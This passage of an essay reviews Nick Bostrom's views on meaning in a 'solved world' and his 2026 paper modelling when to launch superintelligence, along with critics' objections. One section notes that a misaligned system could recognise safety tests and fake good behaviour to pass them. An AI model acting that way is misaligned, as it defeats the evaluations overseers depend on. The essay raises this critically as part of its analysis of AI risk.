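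Bostrom then offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". The purpose must take in much of a person's life and connect it with something beyond everyday concerns. It doesn't have to make the person useful, so a life devoted to virtuously appreciating the good could qualify. Hammerton considers the theory plausible and assembled from familiar parts, but notes that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals.

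In Bostrom's favour, people often find meaning in lives that achieved nothing. A doctor who spent decades on a vaccine that never worked seems to have lived meaningfully. But she was trying to produce something of value and had reason to think she might, whereas someone in a solved world knows from the start that a machine could do better. Her example suggests that meaning doesn't require success, but it doesn't show that appreciation alone is enough.

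Bostrom may also concede too much to Metz. If a man cooks dinner for a friend when a machine would have cooked a better one, he still produces value, but he makes little difference to how much value there is. Whether deep redundancy removes meaning on a theory like Metz's depends on whether the theory requires people to produce value or to make a difference to how much there is. If producing it is enough, a good deal of meaning could survive.

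### Whose values?

People in a solved world could redesign human nature, so someone tormented by uselessness could remove their wish to be useful. Harris considered a simpler change to the brain in *Free Will* (2012), where he imagined a safe cure for psychopathy that could be added to the food supply like vitamin D. He argued that it would make no sense to withhold the cure from a murderer as a punishment. Nearly everyone would call that cure an improvement, but the wish to be useful is not obviously a defect, so a person deciding whether to remove it has to choose between the standards they hold now and those they would hold afterwards.

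People may also be able to lose the wish for purpose without surgery. McCluskey notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and he thinks this is a better answer than most of those Bostrom develops, though Bostrom mentions it only briefly. Harris, who teaches meditation, would probably be sympathetic. In *Waking Up* (2014), he argued that people can find a kind of well-being that doesn't depend on satisfying their desires.

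McCluskey complains more broadly that Bostrom tries too hard to satisfy the values of the people who now debate utopia. McCluskey expects his own attitude to purpose would change greatly if he lived for millions of years. The economist Robin Hanson writes more bluntly in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* that Bostrom asks the question about people much like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies", and says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Hanson also thinks it unlikely that creatures like present humans would long remain rich, peaceful and in control of a world full of far more capable beings. He is more interested in what those beings would do.

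These objections seriously weaken *Deep Utopia* as a forecast, but less so as a study of what people value now, which was one of Bostrom's stated aims. Still, the narrower his sample of values is, the fewer people will learn about their own from the book.

Unlike Bostrom, who asks what would still matter if every practical problem were solved, the philosopher Stephen Cave is concerned with choices that people have to make while many of those problems remain. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), he argues that averting apocalypse is not enough and that people must decide which transformations they want from artificial general intelligence. Drawing on the turmoil of the twentieth century, he recommends a "pragmatic utopianism" of humility and hope that concentrates on the conditions for human flourishing. The essay appeared with the DeepMind Institute, a new platform whose pieces do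 not represent Google's official view, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026).

In an essay for the research organization Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill departs further from Bostrom's method. He distinguishes utopianism, which starts by working out an ideal end state, from what he calls "viatopia". One version of viatopia is a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and can debate what a good life is. People could then put off deciding what to live for in a solved world, as long as they could still decide later.

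*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a big AI lab who expected a superintelligence, with luck a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying. People under such a ruler might enjoy all the pleasures and games Bostrom describes, but they couldn't choose a different life if the ruler disagreed.

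## Bostrom on AI risk since the conversation, 2025 and 2026

How much risk people should accept for a good future depends partly on whose interests count. Harris's topic list for the subscriber-only part of the episode includes humanity's "cosmic endowment", longtermism, and the ethics of small probabilities of large outcomes. All three belong to the impersonal view, which judges choices by all the value they lead to, including the lives of people who may exist later. In 2026 Bostrom published a paper that takes the person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist. He found that on this view even a high risk from AI could be worth taking, which dismayed some readers who had learned to worry about AI from him.

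### The impersonal view

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that humanity's descendants could reach and use. It could support so many lives that, if every life counts equally, nearly all the value at stake lies in the far future. Longtermists conclude that protecting that future should be a moral priority today.

Bostrom concluded in *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper, that safety matters far more than speed, even though stars burn unused until someone can reach them. If a civilization would flourish for a billion years provided it survived, it loses 1 per cent of that time by delaying ten million years. The delay is worthwhile if it makes survival even one percentage point more likely.

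Whether to pause then depends on whether waiting makes survival more likely, and Bostrom had doubts about that from the start. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he thought people would probably build superintelligence sooner or later, and already saw it as protection against other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology. He therefore concluded that the total risk would be lowest if they built it with great care but as soon as possible. In *Superintelligence*, he added that people alive today have another reason to want it soon, because they may otherwise die before it arrives.

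The impersonal view also has a problem with small probabilities. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. This follows if 10^16 people could live in the future, because one chance in 100 million of saving 10^16 lives saves 100 million on average. But it makes a project with that tiny chance of success as good as one that is certain to save 100 million people. Nobody can measure such a small chance, or even be sure that the project doesn't make things worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls writing in a 2016 book that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking Bostrom's claim literally. He feels the same about the new paper, although it leaves out the future people whose numbers made the old claim so extreme.

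### Launching now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), begins with the call for a global ban on advanced AI in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics often use, because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette goes home safe.

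His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

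(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after the launch. If life lasted 60 years and also became twice as good, the limit would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

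Bostrom's *x* is narrower than P(doom) as people usually define it, because it covers only human extinction. He points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than 97 per cent. But a dictator with obedient machines could keep people in misery for as long as a benevolent system could keep them happy. If such a life were as bad as the good one would be good, and this were the only way a launch could fail, the limit would fall from 97 per cent to about 49. Bostrom's model does not include this outcome, even though he had discussed AI-powered oppression at length in his 2024 interviews.

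He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, including the simulation argument and digital minds with moral status. He thinks they matter but would obscure simpler points. He told Harris that digital minds were one of the subjects he had come to stress since 2014, so future generations are not the only concern of his that the paper leaves out.

### Waiting for safety work

People can also launch later, after more research has made the technology safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk from AI shrinks by a fixed proportion each year while people go on dying at the usual rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of research removes more danger than the year itself brings. If *s* is the rate at which research reduces the risk, the best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

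(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*).

If it is already lower than that, people should launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates, this formula gives the following waits:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
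| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is moderate, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress usually makes it pointless.

The waits in the middle column also depend heavily on the person-affecting view. On that view, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait nine years and then launch with nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone. On the impersonal view, the deaths of individuals during the wait matter much less than the survival of civilization. If other dangers give civilization a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction each year, the best course is to wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is below 1 per cent.

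Bostrom then relaxes some assumptions. Many people care less about distant years, which makes the centuries they might gain less valuable. Discounting the future at 3 per cent a year lengthens the nine-year wait to about eleven years. If life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can instead shorten the wait, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. But once the future is attractive enough, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the best launch date, since the main concern is already to live to see it.

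People also tend to be cautious about gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional year worth less than the one before, using a degree of risk aversion taken from health economics. This lengthens the waits somewhat, and in the simple model it lowers the limit from 97 per cent to about 93 per cent.

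That adjustment seems too weak. A person with the risk aversion Bostrom uses would turn down the coin flip but would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for double the years. Some people might accept that, especially if they were old or ill, but it is hard to believe that most would.

The best date also varies by person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they have more reason to want an early launch, and giving extra weight to the worst-off brings the date forward. Someone who thinks a life is more or less complete at about seventy would want a later date. Bostrom rejects that idea, suspecting that people hold it mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with old age. An anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence would change the calculation much more. If people became confident that age-related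 decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, since most of them would still be alive.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Until someone can build superintelligence, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can probe it, restrain it and use its abilities to help with the work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns.

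This is why Bostrom often favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for a few months to a few years before full deployment, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A month of waiting adds the most safety just after the system becomes available. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth hurrying through the earlier stage to reach that period sooner. In one case where the capability would arrive in five years by default, the best launch date is 1.3 years away.

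Bostrom assumes this burst of progress, and much of his argument depends on it. Engineers plausibly learn more from a real machine than from a prototype. But if a system with bad goals can fake good behaviour, as Bostrom himself warned in *Superintelligence*, tests on the finished system could reassure engineers without showing whether it is safe. In the new paper's model of safety testing, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 per cent of the time, so repeated testing gradually separates terrible systems from tolerable ones. A system that recognized the tests and behaved well to pass them would fail less often than its risk implies.

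Companies may also be unable to stop at the crucial moment. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. However, he puts the current lead at a few months and says it is unclear who has it. According to Shortform's *#2525*, a summary of his appearance on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, he believes a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could vastly improve safety, but doubts competition will allow a voluntary one.

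A government or an international agreement could make a pause last longer, but Bostrom lists many ways this might go wrong. If the pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Research may move to secret programmes, to less cooperative states, or to the military if the rules exempt national security. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. Enforcing a worldwide ban could require an apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do harm, by discrediting those who gave the warning or by provoking AI companies to unite against safety researchers.

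Most of these dangers seem real, but Bostrom gives no comparable list of ways hurrying could go wrong. Racing towards the capability might intensify the competition that makes the later pause difficult, and it would leave less time to prepare the institutions that would have to manage it. He says that calls for a pause could have good side effects, such as more money for safety research. He also says that his analysis does not by itself justify any particular policy, since nobody controls the date and every attempt to change it has other consequences.

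### Häggström's objections and Bostrom's replies

Häggström objects strongly to that last statement. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, and he accepts that Bostrom still considers extinction through AI a serious possibility. But the decision to leave future generations out shocked him. Bostrom says openly that he takes the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work, but Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause". He expects readers to conclude that superintelligence should come soon, and when anyone objects, Bostrom can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he puts off, especially if there may be no time left for the later work.

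He also argues that the paper misrepresents the people it does count. Many of them care about what happens after their deaths, so leaving out future generations also leaves out some of the wishes of the living. Bostrom's section on concern for others is about living relatives and friends, and he suggests that the effects may roughly cancel because the young and the old care about each other. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000.

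His third complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The lack of consent is a serious problem for the comparison with surgery, because a patient can refuse a dangerous operation even if a surgeon recommends it and other people agree to it.

Another weakness of the comparison is that when a patient dies in surgery, everyone else lives on. Bostrom notes that his *x* could equally stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill, so in his model a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of one person in ten. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, but most people would probably think the chance of everyone dying much worse, because the death of one person in ten would still leave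 billions of people, with their families, countries and unfinished projects.

Bostrom answered similar criticism from readers online. He said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament", where a person who is unsure which moral theory is right gives each some influence over the decision. He said that when ethics is complicated, it helps to work out the implications of one part at a time. His earlier papers had done this for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave, and he asked whether critics would condemn those papers too. He granted that governments give future people some weight, but pointed out that they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people alive now.

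This is a good defence of studying the view on its own, and there is also a mathematical reason to do so. If each of 10^16 future people counts for even one ten-thousandth as much as a person alive now, together they still outweigh today's eight billion by more than a hundred to one. Adding the two views together would give almost the same answer as the impersonal view alone, so anyone who wants the interests of living people to make a difference needs something like the parliament.

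The defence works less well for how Bostrom presents his results. He writes without qualification in his conclusions that surgery is the right analogy, and he offers a slogan as a possible practical implication a few lines after saying that no policy follows. Readers may remember the slogan but not that it rests on a view Bostrom doesn't fully hold. His replies also don't help settle the question of consent.

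### Whether Bostrom changed his mind

Häggström suggests that *Deep Utopia* was an early hint of this turn, because it argues that life without work could remain meaningful. He mentions another hint in an October 2025 interview with Jonas von Essen. McCluskey's guess that Bostrom wrote the book to head off a revolt against AI would fit this interpretation.

*Deep Utopia* is in effect a long discussion of the paper's *q*₁, the quality of life after a successful launch. If that life were only a tenth as good as life now, the limit on acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97 per cent to about 71. If it were less than a thirty-fifth as good, no risk would be worth taking. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on life in a solved world being worth living, though it needn't be nearly as good as he hopes.

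But Bostrom had already set out versions of the case for speed in 2003 and 2014, before the book. He has also continued to describe the danger as real. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) quotes him as saying of AI progress that "it's all happening now" and that he was impressed by its speed. In the undated *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Raskin asked whether he felt lucky that his subject had become so fashionable. Bostrom answered that it would have been better if his warnings had turned out to be false, and called the difficulties people now have with alignment "an unfortunate vindication".

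According to the description of *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Most Interesting Thing in AI, Bostrom believes people should keep building AI "even at the risk of annihilation". The wording is the programme's, but it is consistent with everything else he said. On the person-affecting view, someone can think that AI may well kill everyone and still want to build it, because people alive now would die without it too. So Bostrom's estimate of the danger may have hardly changed since 2014, while the moral view he works from in print has changed a great deal. He has left the impersonal version of the timing analysis for future work, so readers can't yet see how long he would wait if future people counted too.
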